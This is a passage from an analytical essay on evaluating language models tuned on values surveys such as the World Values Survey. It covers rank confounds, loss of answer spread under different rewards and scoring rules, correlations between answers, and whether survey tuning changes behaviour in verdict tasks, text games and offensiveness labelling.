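Comparing models is even harder when one developer has trained on survey-like questions and another hasn't. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They don't consider it cheating, as training on the test questions themselves would be. To make scores comparable, they propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing any of them.

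Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared older and newer models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Newer models appeared to get more out of a given amount of computing power than older ones, but once all the models had received the same training, old and new ones followed the same trend.

Cao and colleagues gave seven models the same training, and their results suggest how such training would affect survey scores. Before training, the models' average similarities ranged from 0.613 to 0.765. Afterwards, they ranged from 0.801 to 0.826, and Llama 3 8B Instruct had moved from last place to second. One round of training removed most of the original differences between the models. The remaining differences are small enough that a different set of questions might well change the order.

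Equal training suits a buyer who plans to tune the chosen model to predict survey results. It doesn't suit a claim about the values a model expresses by default, because the training changes the answers needed as evidence. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) develop the method further in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* and make a similar distinction. They see equal training as a way to measure what models can achieve after adaptation, and direct testing as still useful for models that people will use as they are.

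Zhang and colleagues also found that, after equal training, a single number per model was nearly enough to account for its scores on all their benchmarks. They count this as a success because different benchmarks then rank the models in the same order. The same result on surveys would also have a drawback, because a high score for Indonesia would mostly indicate that the model is generally capable.

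The comparison also depends partly on the training data. According to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), tuning one base model on different reasoning datasets can lead to substantially different results. For surveys, an organiser would have to decide whether to train all the models on American or worldwide questions, and on which subjects. That decision could favour some models over others, so the organiser should make it before seeing any scores.

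Giving every model the same training also doesn't help if a developer has already trained its model on the test questions. That model would probably still reproduce many of the answers after the shared training.

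## Checking that the spread of opinion survives tuning

Cao and colleagues trained their models on the full distribution of each country's answers, which spread out the models' probabilities. A developer can instead train on one respondent's answer at a time and count how often the model gets it right. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, found that such training usually made models more accurate but made their simulated populations more uniform.

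Dispersion retention measures the loss of spread by dividing the standard deviation of a model's simulated answers by that of the human answers. A value of 1 means the two spreads match, 0 means every simulated respondent gives the same answer, and a value above 1 means the simulated respondents disagree with each other more than real people do.

### Higher accuracy, less disagreement

Ziaei used World Values Survey answers from 12 countries. For each respondent, the model read a description of about 60 words that gave the person's age, sex, country and religion, and how traditional, trusting and socially active they were. It had to give that person's answer as a single number. Ziaei trained the model on 15 questions and tested it on six, which were about the importance of family, men as political leaders, confidence in religious institutions, confidence in the government, homosexuality and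 wife-beating. The test set contained 10,000 respondent-question pairs.

The test covered eleven models with no survey training and five versions trained on the World Values Survey (WVS). The table compares those five with the models they started from. The Wasserstein distance is in steps of the answer scale, and lower is better.

| Model and survey training | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance | Dispersion retention |
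|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B, none | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Tulu 3 70B, preference training | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, none | 38.4% | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, supervised training | 52.9% | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, preference training | 53.0% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, reward for exact matches | 38.6% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, reward for common answers | 47.5% | 0.84 | 0.21 |

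In supervised training, the model learns to produce the respondent's answer. In preference training (here DPO), it learns to prefer that answer to a different answer from someone else. The last two rows use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a reward for each.

The tuned Tulu model was the most accurate of all 16, but 57.9% is less impressive than it sounds. Always giving each question's most common answer scores 52.6%. Only four of the 16 models beat that, three of them by less than half a percentage point. Giving each country's own most common answer scores 63.2%, more than any model, with no spread at all. (That figure is slightly flattering, because the most common answers come from the test data.)

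The tuned Tulu kept half of the human standard deviation overall, or a quarter of the variance. It kept between 70% and 87% of the standard deviation in five Western countries, but only 25% in Kenya, 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria. This loss does not show up in accuracy, which was higher for Nigeria (60.9%) and Ethiopia (66.5%) than for the United States (53.1%).

On one question, respondents rate how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10. The tuned Tulu answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in the 11 countries with data, so its 79% accuracy is just the share of people who answered 1. Kenyans' answers averaged 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95. An organisation that used this model to plan a campaign against domestic violence in Kenya would see no sign that anyone there thinks wife-beating can be justified.

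GPT-4o, which had no survey training, also answered 1 every time. Ziaei suggests that such models settle on the socially approved answer. They may, but 1 is also the most common answer, so maximizing accuracy alone would produce the same result.

### The reward that backfired

The reward for common answers was meant to make the simulated population more realistic. The model's reward for each answer was proportional to how many people in the same country had given it. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5% and the Wasserstein distance improved from 1.01 to 0.84, but dispersion retention fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

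A small example explains the collapse. Suppose 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a country's respondents choose options 1 to 4, and the model chooses them with probabilities q₁ to q₄. Its average reward is

0.4q₁ + 0.3q₂ + 0.2q₃ + 0.1q₄.

A model that samples answers in proportion to the human shares gets an average reward of 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. A model that always answers 1 gets 0.40. Moving probability from any other option to option 1 increases the average reward, so the best strategy is to give the most common answer every time. (Ziaei divided the reward by the largest share, which changes the two figures to 0.75 and 1 but not their order.) The reward for an answer also depends only on the country and the question, so a model that maximised it would ignore the personal descriptions and give the same answer for every Nigerian.

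Exact-match accuracy creates the same incentive. A model that samples answers in the same proportions as the respondents agrees with a randomly chosen respondent 30% of the time, while a model that always answers 1 agrees 40% of the time. A developer who chooses between checkpoints by accuracy therefore favours models whose answers vary less, even if training used no such reward.

The Wasserstein distance can improve during such a collapse because it also depends on where the answers lie on the scale. A model that answers 2 every time has no spread, but its distance of 0.8 is better than the 1.0 of a model that has exactly the right spread but gets the four shares backwards (10, 20, 30 and 40%). Qwen's answers started far from the human ones, so moving them to roughly the right part of the scale improved its distance despite the lost spread.

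A proper scoring rule avoids the problem because a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The logarithmic loss is one such rule. It equals −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the answer a person actually chose. In the example, the true probabilities have an average loss of 1.28, while putting 97% on option 1 and 1% on each of the others raises it to 2.78.

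*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) explains why tuning can reproduce the spread of human answers even when each training example contains only one person's answer. The average loss equals the entropy of the human answers, which doesn't depend on the model, plus the KL divergence between the share of people who gave each answer and the model's probabilities. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match those shares.

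The quadratic rule is closer to the reward that failed. Its score is 2q − Σqᵢ², where q is again the probability given to the answer the person chose. On average, the first term equals twice the expression above, and the second penalises concentrated probabilities. Honest probabilities now score 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, and certainty about option 1 scores 0.80 − 1 = −0.20.

### What instruction tuning had already removed

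Survey training caused only part of the loss of spread in Tulu. Ai2, a research institute, built Tulu in several stages from Meta's base model Llama 3.1 70B, and Ziaei tested the model after each stage. The survey training started from the preference-tuned version.

| Stage | Accuracy | Retention, all countries | Five Western countries | Seven others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
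| Supervised instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| General preference tuning | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| General reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Survey preference training | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The first round of instruction tuning lowered retention by 0.63, and survey training lowered it by a further 0.14. The gap between Western and other countries also opened during instruction tuning, and survey training widened it only from 0.37 to 0.43. A developer who reports retention only after survey tuning could therefore blame the survey data for a loss that mostly happened earlier. Qwen's gap between Western and other countries, however, was at most 0.08 in nearly every version.

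The base model also misrepresented human disagreement. Its answers were more spread out than people's, and its numerical answers were on average further from people's real ones than those of any later stage. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found a similar contrast in experiments where models judged short descriptions of people. Instruction-tuned models' repeated answers varied less than humans' did, while base models were less reliable and gave many more invalid answers. Some of the spread that instruction tuning removed was probably noise.

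### One answer per person

The test itself also limits the spread, because the model gives one answer for each description. If Y is a person's answer and X is the description, the variance of the human answers splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)].

The spread of survey answers has two parts. The first is the variance between the average answers of people with different descriptions, and the second is disagreement among people who share a description. A model that predicts the average answer for each description can reproduce only the first. Ziaei grouped about 462,000 survey records by description and estimated that a perfect predictor of averages would have a dispersion retention of only about 0.31. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) found the same compression in ordinary statistical models, which reproduced the human averages almost exactly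 but not the spread.

By this standard, the tuned Tulu's answers for Britain vary too much. Their retention is 0.87, but the descriptions support only 0.35. For Nigeria, retention is 0.11 and the descriptions support 0.31, and Ziaei concludes that the model ignores differences the descriptions support.

That conclusion is too strong, because the bound applies to averages and the model answers in whole numbers. Suppose 60% of every group in a country answer 1 and the groups differ only in how the rest answer. The averages vary, but the most accurate whole-number prediction is 1 for everyone. The most common answer can also vary more between groups than the average does. If 51% of one group and 49% of another say yes, the averages are nearly equal, but the most common answer is yes in the first group and no in the second.

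Training with cross-entropy, another name for the logarithmic loss, leads to the whole distribution of answers for each description. Ziaei also writes that it leads to the average answer, which is incorrect. The spread disappears only if someone then keeps just the most likely answer, as in the main tests.

### Trying to get the spread back

If the model still has the right probabilities, sampling from them should restore the spread. Ziaei tried this with the two preference-trained models, but it hardly helped. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, Tulu's retention rose from 0.50 to 0.51 and Qwen's from 0.62 to 0.65. Only 3.7% of Tulu's answers changed, and the Wasserstein distances barely changed. Higher temperatures remain untested.

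Preference training may explain why, since it is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose everyone has the same description and the shares are again 40, 30, 20 and 10%. Each training pair consists of one person's answer and a different answer from someone else. In pairs of options 1 and 2, option 1 is the preferred answer about 54% of the time, or odds of 7 to 6. The method has a setting β, which was 0.05 here, and at the minimum of its loss the model multiplies its starting odds between the two options by

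(7/6)^(1/β) = (7/6)²⁰ ≈ 22.

A model that started with the correct shares would end up putting about 97% on option 1. This is only a rough guide, because real training stops before that point and real descriptions differ. The temperature test did not include the version of Tulu from before its survey training, so Tulu may already have been very confident at that stage.

Supervised training does use a proper scoring rule, but Ziaei did not report sampled answers from the supervised model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason to expect a better result. It tested supervised training with four models on each of three surveys, including the WVS. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all 12 combinations of model and survey came within 10% of the ideal value on a measure of answer diversity. Smaller training sets could make diversity worse.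 Together, the two studies suggest that how a model is trained and how its answers are sampled matter more than whether it has seen survey data.

Ziaei also asked GPT-4o to state the probability of each answer, then drew one answer per respondent from those probabilities. On wife-beating, retention rose from 0.00 to 1.02, so GPT-4o evidently had some information about disagreement that its single answers didn't show. On the importance of family, however, retention rose to 2.02, and overall it rose from 0.61 to 1.34. Accuracy fell from 51.2% to 39.5%, though sampling would lower accuracy somewhat even if the stated probabilities were correct.

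The last remedy, mixing, took the answers for about 5% of respondents, chosen at random, from the untuned Qwen instead of the tuned Tulu. On 8,005 test pairs that weren't used to set the 5% share, retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and the Wasserstein distance improved from 0.54 to 0.51, while accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. Nigeria's retention rose only from 0.13 to 0.36. Ziaei takes this as a sign of a deeper gap in how the model represents such populations. The test can't establish that, because it adds answers from a different, less accurate model and so provides little evidence about how Tulu itself represents them.

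Mixing also shows how easily dispersion retention could become a misleading target. On the wife-beating question, Nigerians' answers had a standard deviation of 1.99. A model that answered 1 for 95% of Nigerians and 10 for a random 5% would have a standard deviation of 1.96, and so a retention of 0.98. Yet its answers would not reflect who holds which view or how many people choose the answers in between.

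In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), fine-tuning raised the average variance of simulated answers from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the 0.10 for human answers. But the simulated and human distributions still differed in a statistical test on at least 21 of the 22 questions. The simulated answers clustered on one or two options, while people used the whole scale.

Ziaei's figures for particular countries need some caution because they rest on six questions from one survey and have wide margins of error. Some descriptions also contain information derived from two of the test questions. All the prompts were in English, and Ziaei tried reinforcement learning on survey answers only with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen. None of this affects the argument about the reward, which follows from the formula.

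### Which answers go together

A simulated population can have the right spread of answers on every question and still have the wrong combinations of answers. Suppose half of a country wants less immigration, half considers religion very important, and 40% hold both views. A model that assigns the two answers independently matches the country on each question, but only 25% of its simulated respondents hold both views. Averaging question-by-question scores cannot detect this error.

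Libovický measured how closely correlations between survey answers matched those of human populations for the four small models whose decoding he compared. He had each model answer all 143 questions within a single conversation and counted each conversation as one respondent. He then calculated the correlation between every pair of questions and the distance between the model's table of correlations and a country's. Between human populations, this distance ranged from 0.64 (China and Iran) to 0.95 (the United States and Iran).

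Mistral, with reasoning and sampling, came closest to Americans' average answers, but its correlation distance from Americans was 1.62. Its answers were too strongly correlated with one another, as if each respondent followed a few simple principles. In the same set-up, Llama matched the averages less well but had a smaller correlation distance, 1.29. Across models, set-ups, languages and countries, closer averages tended to go with worse correlations, though the relationship was fairly weak (−0.39). Libovický had not tuned these models on the survey, so tuning to match it can't have caused this pattern.

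*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making a small model, Phi-3 Mini, resemble ten groups such as Germans, women or conservatives. One was to describe the group in the prompt, and the other was to use OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model, each fine-tuned on Reddit posts from one group's forums. On 193 WVS questions, OpinionGPT matched the answer distributions better than the prompts did for eight of the ten groups. The prompts reduced the spread of answers, while OpinionGPT often produced more spread than there is among people.

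The researchers then looked at which questions correlate across the ten groups. For instance, if groups that score high on the importance of family also score high on respect for authority, those two questions correlate. The researchers calculated this correlation for every pair of questions with ordered answers, then correlated the results with those from the human data. OpinionGPT scored 0.090 and the prompts scored 0.158. Comparing two random halves of the human data gave 0.999, and randomly shuffled answers gave about zero. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 topics, OpinionGPT fell to −0.018 and the prompts rose to 0.240.

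OpinionGPT did better than prompting on single questions but worse on the pattern of correlations between them. Prompting's lead on that pattern is small, though, and OpinionGPT had a slightly lower typical error in the size of the correlations (0.638 against 0.679). OpinionGPT also learned from Reddit rather than survey answers, and the correlations describe differences between groups, not between individuals.

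Huang and colleagues provide evidence about individuals and about training on surveys. They used 21 questions about personal values from the European Social Survey and held out some groups of related questions for testing. Their second measure was the error in Cronbach's alpha, which indicates how consistently people answer questions about the same thing. The results below are for Qwen 3.5 9B on the held-out questions, where lower is better.

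| Method | Error on single questions | Error in consistency |
|---|---|---|
| No survey training | 0.075 | 0.507 |
| Training on separate questions | 0.024 | 0.363 |
| Training on questions in sequence | 0.044 | 0.084 |
| Combined method | 0.024 | 0.078 |

Training on separate questions removed about two thirds of the error on single questions but less than a third of the error in the links between answers. A model that answers each question afresh can link the answers only through the respondent's background. When the model saw its own earlier answers, consistency improved greatly, but the match on single questions got worse. The combined method generates complete questionnaires and then resamples them until the shares of answers to each question match those a separate model predicts. Each questionnaire stays intact, so the links between answers mostly survive. A developer can therefore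 reduce both errors together, but needs to measure both to do so.

### Shifts in values that nobody targeted

Tuning aimed at one value can also change others. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measured this using 264 everyday scenes and many actions that express or suppress particular values. The values fall into the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten broad types, such as security, tradition and power. Models judged the actions before and after an intervention meant to strengthen or weaken one type.

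The simpler measure divides the average shift in another value by the size of the change in the targeted one. If a model's score for tradition rises by 0.5 as intended and its score for power rises by 0.2, the result for power is 0.4. The "tax" measures whether values shift together from scene to scene. It starts from the rank correlation between the shifts in each pair of values and combines all the pairs into one number.

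For prompts with worked examples, the tax ranged only from 0.09 to 0.15 across four models and four target values, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02. The change in the targeted value varied far more. With eight examples, prompts against hedonism changed that value by 0.83 in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and by 0.06 in GPT-4o-mini, but the tax was 0.13 for both. The size of the tax is hard to interpret. Each value correlates perfectly with itself, so the published formula should always give at least 1, and the reported figures must come from a slightly different calculation.

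Chen and Shen also fine-tuned one small Qwen model to give less weight to power. Across six checkpoints per method, the tax ranged from 0.099 to 0.128 for supervised training and from 0.122 to 0.158 for preference training. Preference training also had a larger best gain, 0.125 against 0.029, so its higher tax may partly reflect a stronger intervention.

Counting every shift in untargeted answers that accompanies a shift in targeted ones as a tax, whether or not it is harmful, is too strict for survey matching, because people's values are connected. A better test is whether the untargeted answers moved closer to the country's answers or further away. This test requires survey questions on subjects the developer did not try to improve.

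### What to report beside an average score

Anyone who publishes an average survey-match score for a tuned model can add the following checks at little cost:

- Dispersion retention for each country and question, before and after tuning, with the method of drawing answers. Averages can hide opposite errors. Ziaei's supervised Qwen had a retention of 0.00 on the importance of family and 1.32 on wife-beating, which partly cancel in its overall 0.68.
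- The scores of two simple rules, one that always gives the country's most common answer and one that reproduces the pooled human distribution. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, tested models on an unpublished Korean experiment about buying instant noodles. For the number of packs people bought, no model beat the pooled distribution, even though some matched the human averages well.
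- The average logarithmic loss on individual answers, where the model's option probabilities are available. Unlike accuracy, it does not improve when a model hides real disagreement.
- The correlations between answers, compared with those in two random halves of the human sample. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) adds a stricter comparison, the Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates respondents with the human answer shares and rank correlations. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that a copula did as well as the best language model.
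- The change in error on questions that the developer did not target, with the number that got worse as well as the average.

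## Testing behaviour outside the survey

A developer who tunes a model on Indonesian survey answers may claim that the model acts on Indonesian values, for instance when it gives advice or moderates comments. That claim needs evidence from outside the survey. Only a few studies have tuned models on survey questions and then tested what else changed, and their results conflict.

### Lowering one value at a time

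*Survey-to-Behavior* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that survey tuning can change behaviour. The researchers produced 594 statements that each express one of 20 values, such as tradition, caring or personal security. The model rates how strongly each statement motivates its actions, from 1 (hardly ever) to 6 (consistently). By pairing the statements with differently worded instructions, the researchers created about 16,000 training examples, which trained the model to produce only the rating.

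The researchers first recorded each model's own ratings. They then picked one value, changed its ratings to a low number such as 1, left the other 19 values' ratings unchanged, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They also trained a control model on its own unaltered ratings. Comparing the two models excludes any change that comes only from practice at answering in this form.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B, ratings on new statements about the lowered value fell by an average of 2.03, 2.24 and 1.87 points respectively, while ratings for the other values changed by only 0.12 to 0.21 points.

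The researchers tested behaviour on posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses a friend a large loan. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value most at stake, which in this example was personal security. It also predicted the verdicts that people strongly and weakly committed to that value would reach. The researchers measured how far the tuned model's probabilities moved towards the weak-commitment verdict.

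The measure counts most shifts in probability twice. If 10 percentage points move from "not in the wrong" to "in the wrong", it adds the 10 points lost to the 10 gained, for a total of 20. The gains below are therefore about double the actual shift.

| Value lowered | Posts | Llama | Qwen | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal security | 500 | 5.3 | 34.4 | −6.4 |
| Justice and equality | 500 | 5.2 | 32.6 | 6.1 |
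| Dependability | 500 | 5.4 | 16.4 | 1.3 |
| Freedom of action | 500 | 4.6 | 15.3 | 2.9 |
| Caring | 500 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Obeying rules | 333 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| Reputation | 215 | 1.6 | −0.8 | −4.7 |
| Tolerance | 493 | −2.5 | −4.7 | 3.3 |
| Politeness and respect | 500 | −1.5 | −7.2 | 0.4 |
| All 20 values, weighted by posts | 4,335 | 2.9 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Qwen's verdicts changed by about 17 points on personal security and 16 on justice and equality. The average shift was about 6 points for Qwen, 1.4 for Llama and 0.4 for Falcon, so most of the evidence comes from Qwen. Justice and equality, dependability, freedom of action and caring moved in the expected direction in all three models, but rules, reputation, tolerance and politeness did not. The other 11 values had fewer than 100 posts each, too few for a reliable result. For example, on 20 posts about pleasure, Qwen gained 24.9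 points and Llama lost 48.7.

Nie and colleagues attribute the failure on politeness to a difference in subject between the training statements and the posts. The statements were about saying "please", smiling at strangers and respecting elders, while the posts that GPT-4o labelled as being about politeness concerned complicated relationships, such as a falling-out between two fan fiction writers. The statements about dependability, such as keeping promises to friends, were much closer in subject to the dependability posts.

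A large change in ratings did not guarantee a large change in verdicts. Qwen's ratings for tolerance fell by 2.81 points, but its verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction. Its verdicts on justice and equality moved more than on almost any other value, though its ratings fell by only 1.24 points. Across the nine values in the table, the changes in Qwen's ratings and verdicts are slightly negatively correlated.

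The published gains also cover only posts about the value that the training lowered. If lowering personal security had made Qwen more likely to blame whoever wrote a post, whatever the post was about, the gain on posts like the one about the loan would look the same. Running that model on posts about other values would show whether this had happened.

### The same training in text games

Nie and colleagues also had the models play MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text adventures in which the player picks each action by number. The benchmark measures how often the player seeks power, harms other characters or breaks moral rules, on a scale where 100 is the average score of a player who chooses at random. This time the researchers tested four profiles with different aims, each of which changed five or six values at once.

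| Profile used in training | Qwen, power-seeking | Qwen, harm to others | Llama, power-seeking | Llama, moral violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own ratings (control) | 128.3 | 193.5 | 94.3 | 88.5 |
| Higher game score | 127.0 | 193.7 | 101.0 | 99.3 |
| Less power-seeking | 102.2 | 102.0 | 96.6 | 92.8 |
| Fewer moral violations | 127.7 | 189.7 | 98.4 | 91.7 |
| Less harm to others | 112.7 | 141.3 | 94.5 | 92.4 |

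Training Qwen on the profile against power-seeking reduced its power-seeking by a fifth and nearly halved the harm it did. That is a large change from training on just ratings of statements, but it only brought Qwen down to the level of a random player, roughly where the other two models already were.

The profile against moral violations also raised justice and lowered dominance, but it barely changed how much harm Qwen did. In Llama, all four profiles increased both power-seeking and violations, including the three meant to improve the model's behaviour, though some of these increases are small enough to be chance. Falcon hardly changed. Survey training can evidently affect what a model does over a long game, but nobody could have predicted the size of the effect from the ratings, or in Llama's case even its direction.

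### Training on a country's answers

Unlike these experiments, *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried to match human populations. They trained ten versions of each model, each on WVS answers from one culture (Iraq and Jordan for Arabic, for example), and asked each version whether texts were offensive by the standards of the country concerned. The test used 68,607 texts from 59 datasets already labelled for offensiveness. The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines the share of offensive texts a model catches with the share of the texts it flags that are offensive.

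After WVS training, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 23.8 to 27.2, while the instruction-tuned version's fell from 30.0 to 28.0. The share of unusable responses dropped from 20% to 15% for the base version and from 21% to 11% for the instruction-tuned one. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that the training made the models better at following instructions without necessarily improving their grasp of cultural values. A control like the one in *Survey-to-Behavior* would have separated the two effects.

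They also tested every version on every culture's texts. If the training had taught Korean values, the Korean version should do best on Korean texts. To calculate a distinctiveness score, they divided the F1 of each culture's own version by the best F1 of any of the ten versions on that culture's texts, then averaged the ratios over the ten cultures. The instruction-tuned Llama scored 0.76.

Ten identical versions would all tie for best and score a perfect 1, so a low score doesn't support the researchers' view that training made the versions too alike. A score of 0.76 means the versions differed in ways that didn't fit the cultures they came from. Noise also lowers the score, because the best of ten results is partly luck. A clearer measure would be how often a culture's own version came first, which would happen one time in ten by chance.

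Next, the researchers added either Wikipedia articles about each culture or NormAd, a collection of short everyday situations that illustrate social norms. Each cell below gives the F1 score on offensiveness, followed by the distinctiveness score.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WVS only | 29.6 / 0.76 | 39.2 / 0.81 | 48.1 / 0.92 |
| WVS and Wikipedia | 31.2 / 0.78 | 37.3 / 0.80 | 46.0 / 0.90 |
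| WVS and NormAd | 40.9 / 0.89 | 40.0 / 0.83 | 47.7 / 0.94 |
| All three | 38.2 / 0.76 | 37.9 / 0.73 | 44.1 / 0.86 |
| NormAd only | 38.4 / 0.85 | 37.1 / 0.79 | 48.3 / 0.91 |

(The paper gives Llama's WVS-only F1 as 28.0 in one place and 29.6 in another. Both are below the untuned 30.0.)

Adding NormAd to the WVS survey data helped Llama a great deal, but NormAd alone achieved most of that gain. For Gemma and Qwen, adding it changed the F1 by less than a point. According to the abstract, narratives consistently make the versions more distinct. This is true of NormAd, but adding Wikipedia lowered the score for two of the three models, and using all three sources never raised it above the WVS-only figure.

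*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) describes the reverse approach, training models on role-played conversations in social situations. This improved the cultural value alignment of several models, so values and conduct may each change when a model is trained on examples of the other.

### Stated values and chosen actions

Even without survey tuning, a model's choices often do not match the values it states. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) used every combination of 12 countries, 11 topics and 56 values. For each combination, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, giving 14,784 actions in total. The researchers asked seven models whether they agreed with each value in that setting and, separately, had them choose between the two actions.

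The two responses conflicted in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases. The paper's main measure, average F1, looks much worse because it excludes every case where the model both endorsed a value and acted on it, and models endorse most values. GPT-4o-mini, the best model, scored 0.56, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.18. Shen and colleagues estimate that random answers would score about 0.3.

The conflicts between stated values and chosen actions mostly ran in opposite directions for GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4. In 1,385 of its 1,421 conflicts, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected the value and then picked the action that expressed it, as a model would if it nearly always picked that action whatever it said about the value. Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed the value and then chose the action against it in 903 of its 1,106 conflicts. GPT-4o-mini's F1 was 0.67 for the United States but 0.47 for the Philippines, so consistency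 in one country can't be taken as evidence of consistency in another.

People, like models, show a gap between the values they report and the values their choices express. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values, then 15,000 multiple-choice questions built from 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice. Each option was an action that expressed a different value. The correlation between the values in the questionnaire and those in the choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people in the United States who took both tests. The correlations appear to compare average profiles across ten values. If so, the 95% interval around 0.41 runs from about −0.30 to 0.83, which is too wide to tell whether people or models are more consistent.

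On the advice questions, the models' average choices correlated at 0.99 with those of the Americans. All ten models, five of them Chinese, made almost identical choices, and the options for some values may simply be better advice for anyone, so the correlation does not show that the models have American values.

Asking a model to reason first doesn't seem to close the gap between its stated values and its behaviour. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated values with the dialogue they wrote for 4,941 scenarios and found that the two still diverged when the models reasoned explicitly. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more reliably than intervening in the reasoning.

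### Values or surface features

Survey tuning might fail to carry over outside the survey because the model learns something easier than the value. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests for this. Suppose a user always chooses assistants that avoid harm and write formally over assistants that promote justice and write informally. These choices fit a preference for avoiding harm and a preference for formal language equally well. With the styles swapped, the model must then predict whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice.

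Nine models followed the value in 30% of 104,725 trials, and every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Increasing the number of examples from five to 40 made no difference. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the figure to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%. Tradition was the only value the models followed about half the time (51%).

The 30% result is less damning than it looks, because the examples support both interpretations and style is easier to notice than a moral principle. There is also no human score on the main test for comparison, since people in the studies that checked the material either knew which value the user held or had descriptions of both options to match. The low result after explicit instructions is harder to excuse. Ashkinaze and colleagues only put examples in the prompt and did no fine-tuning, so their result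 applies to survey tuning by analogy.

In survey data, a value always appears as a particular mark on a form. A model trained on Jordanian answers could therefore learn that religion matters in Jordan, or only that questions mentioning God get a high number. Cao and colleagues' tuned model had apparently learned something similar about the order of the options. A developer could check for this by reversing the scale on some test questions, or by describing a situation in which the devout choice is the unusual one.

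### What might reconcile the results

Nie and colleagues pushed one value in one direction. Every training example about personal security taught the model to lower the same rating, often by several points. A country's profile combines many changes, some up and some down, and shares much with other countries' profiles. That may be why Cao and colleagues' tuned model kept most of its gain when the prompt named the wrong country, and why the ten cultural versions of Llama didn't do best on their own cultures. The game profiles, which changed five or six values together, fall between these two cases and had mixed results.

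The tests also differed in how much they resembled the training. In the Reddit test the model chose a verdict from a fixed list, and in the games it gave a number, much as it had in training. The values that carried over best were those whose training statements covered the same kinds of situation as the Reddit posts. Judging whether a Turkish comment is offensive has little in common with rating the importance of family.

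These explanations are plausible but untested, since the studies also used different models, data and measures. An experiment could separate them by training one copy of a model on a single lowered value and another on a country's full profile, then giving both copies one test close to the survey and one far from it. For now, a developer who has strongly lowered one value can expect some effect in similar situations, at least with a model like Qwen. There is much less reason to expect a model tuned to a whole country's answers to behave like people there.

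### What makes a behavioural test independent evidence

A behavioural test should use a different format from the survey. If the model again rates statements or picks numbered options, an improvement may come from skill at answering questionnaires. Written advice, long conversations and decisions the model makes while using software are less like a questionnaire and closer to how people use these models.

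The test should also have played no part in the tuning. A test derived from the survey's questions, like the dilemmas Dang and colleagues used to test steering, only partly meets this requirement.

Finally, the test should include human data from the population the model is supposed to match. Without it, a test can show that the model's behaviour changed, but not that it came closer to how Indonesians behave. Checking that the model acts consistently with its survey answers can't replace this data, because if people's own choices correlate only moderately with their questionnaire answers, a model that acted perfectly in line with its own would be unlike them.

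Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) show in *Value Portrait* why it's risky to let a language model or an annotator decide which value an item measures. They had 681 people rate how similar replies to real questions were to their own thoughts, then compared the ratings with the same people's scores on a values questionnaire. When they checked samples from two existing datasets this way, only 5% of the items in one and 10% in the other matched their original labels. GPT-4o's labels on the Reddit posts in *Survey-to-Behavior* have not been checked this way.

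Their own benchmark has 520 replies, each rated by about 46 people, and they kept 549 links between a reply and a value with a correlation stronger than 0.3 in either direction. But they tested 5,200 possible links, and with 46 people about 4% would pass that threshold by chance. About 220 links could therefore have appeared even if no reply were related to any value. The models also respond by rating each reply from 1 to 6, so the test is only partly behavioural.

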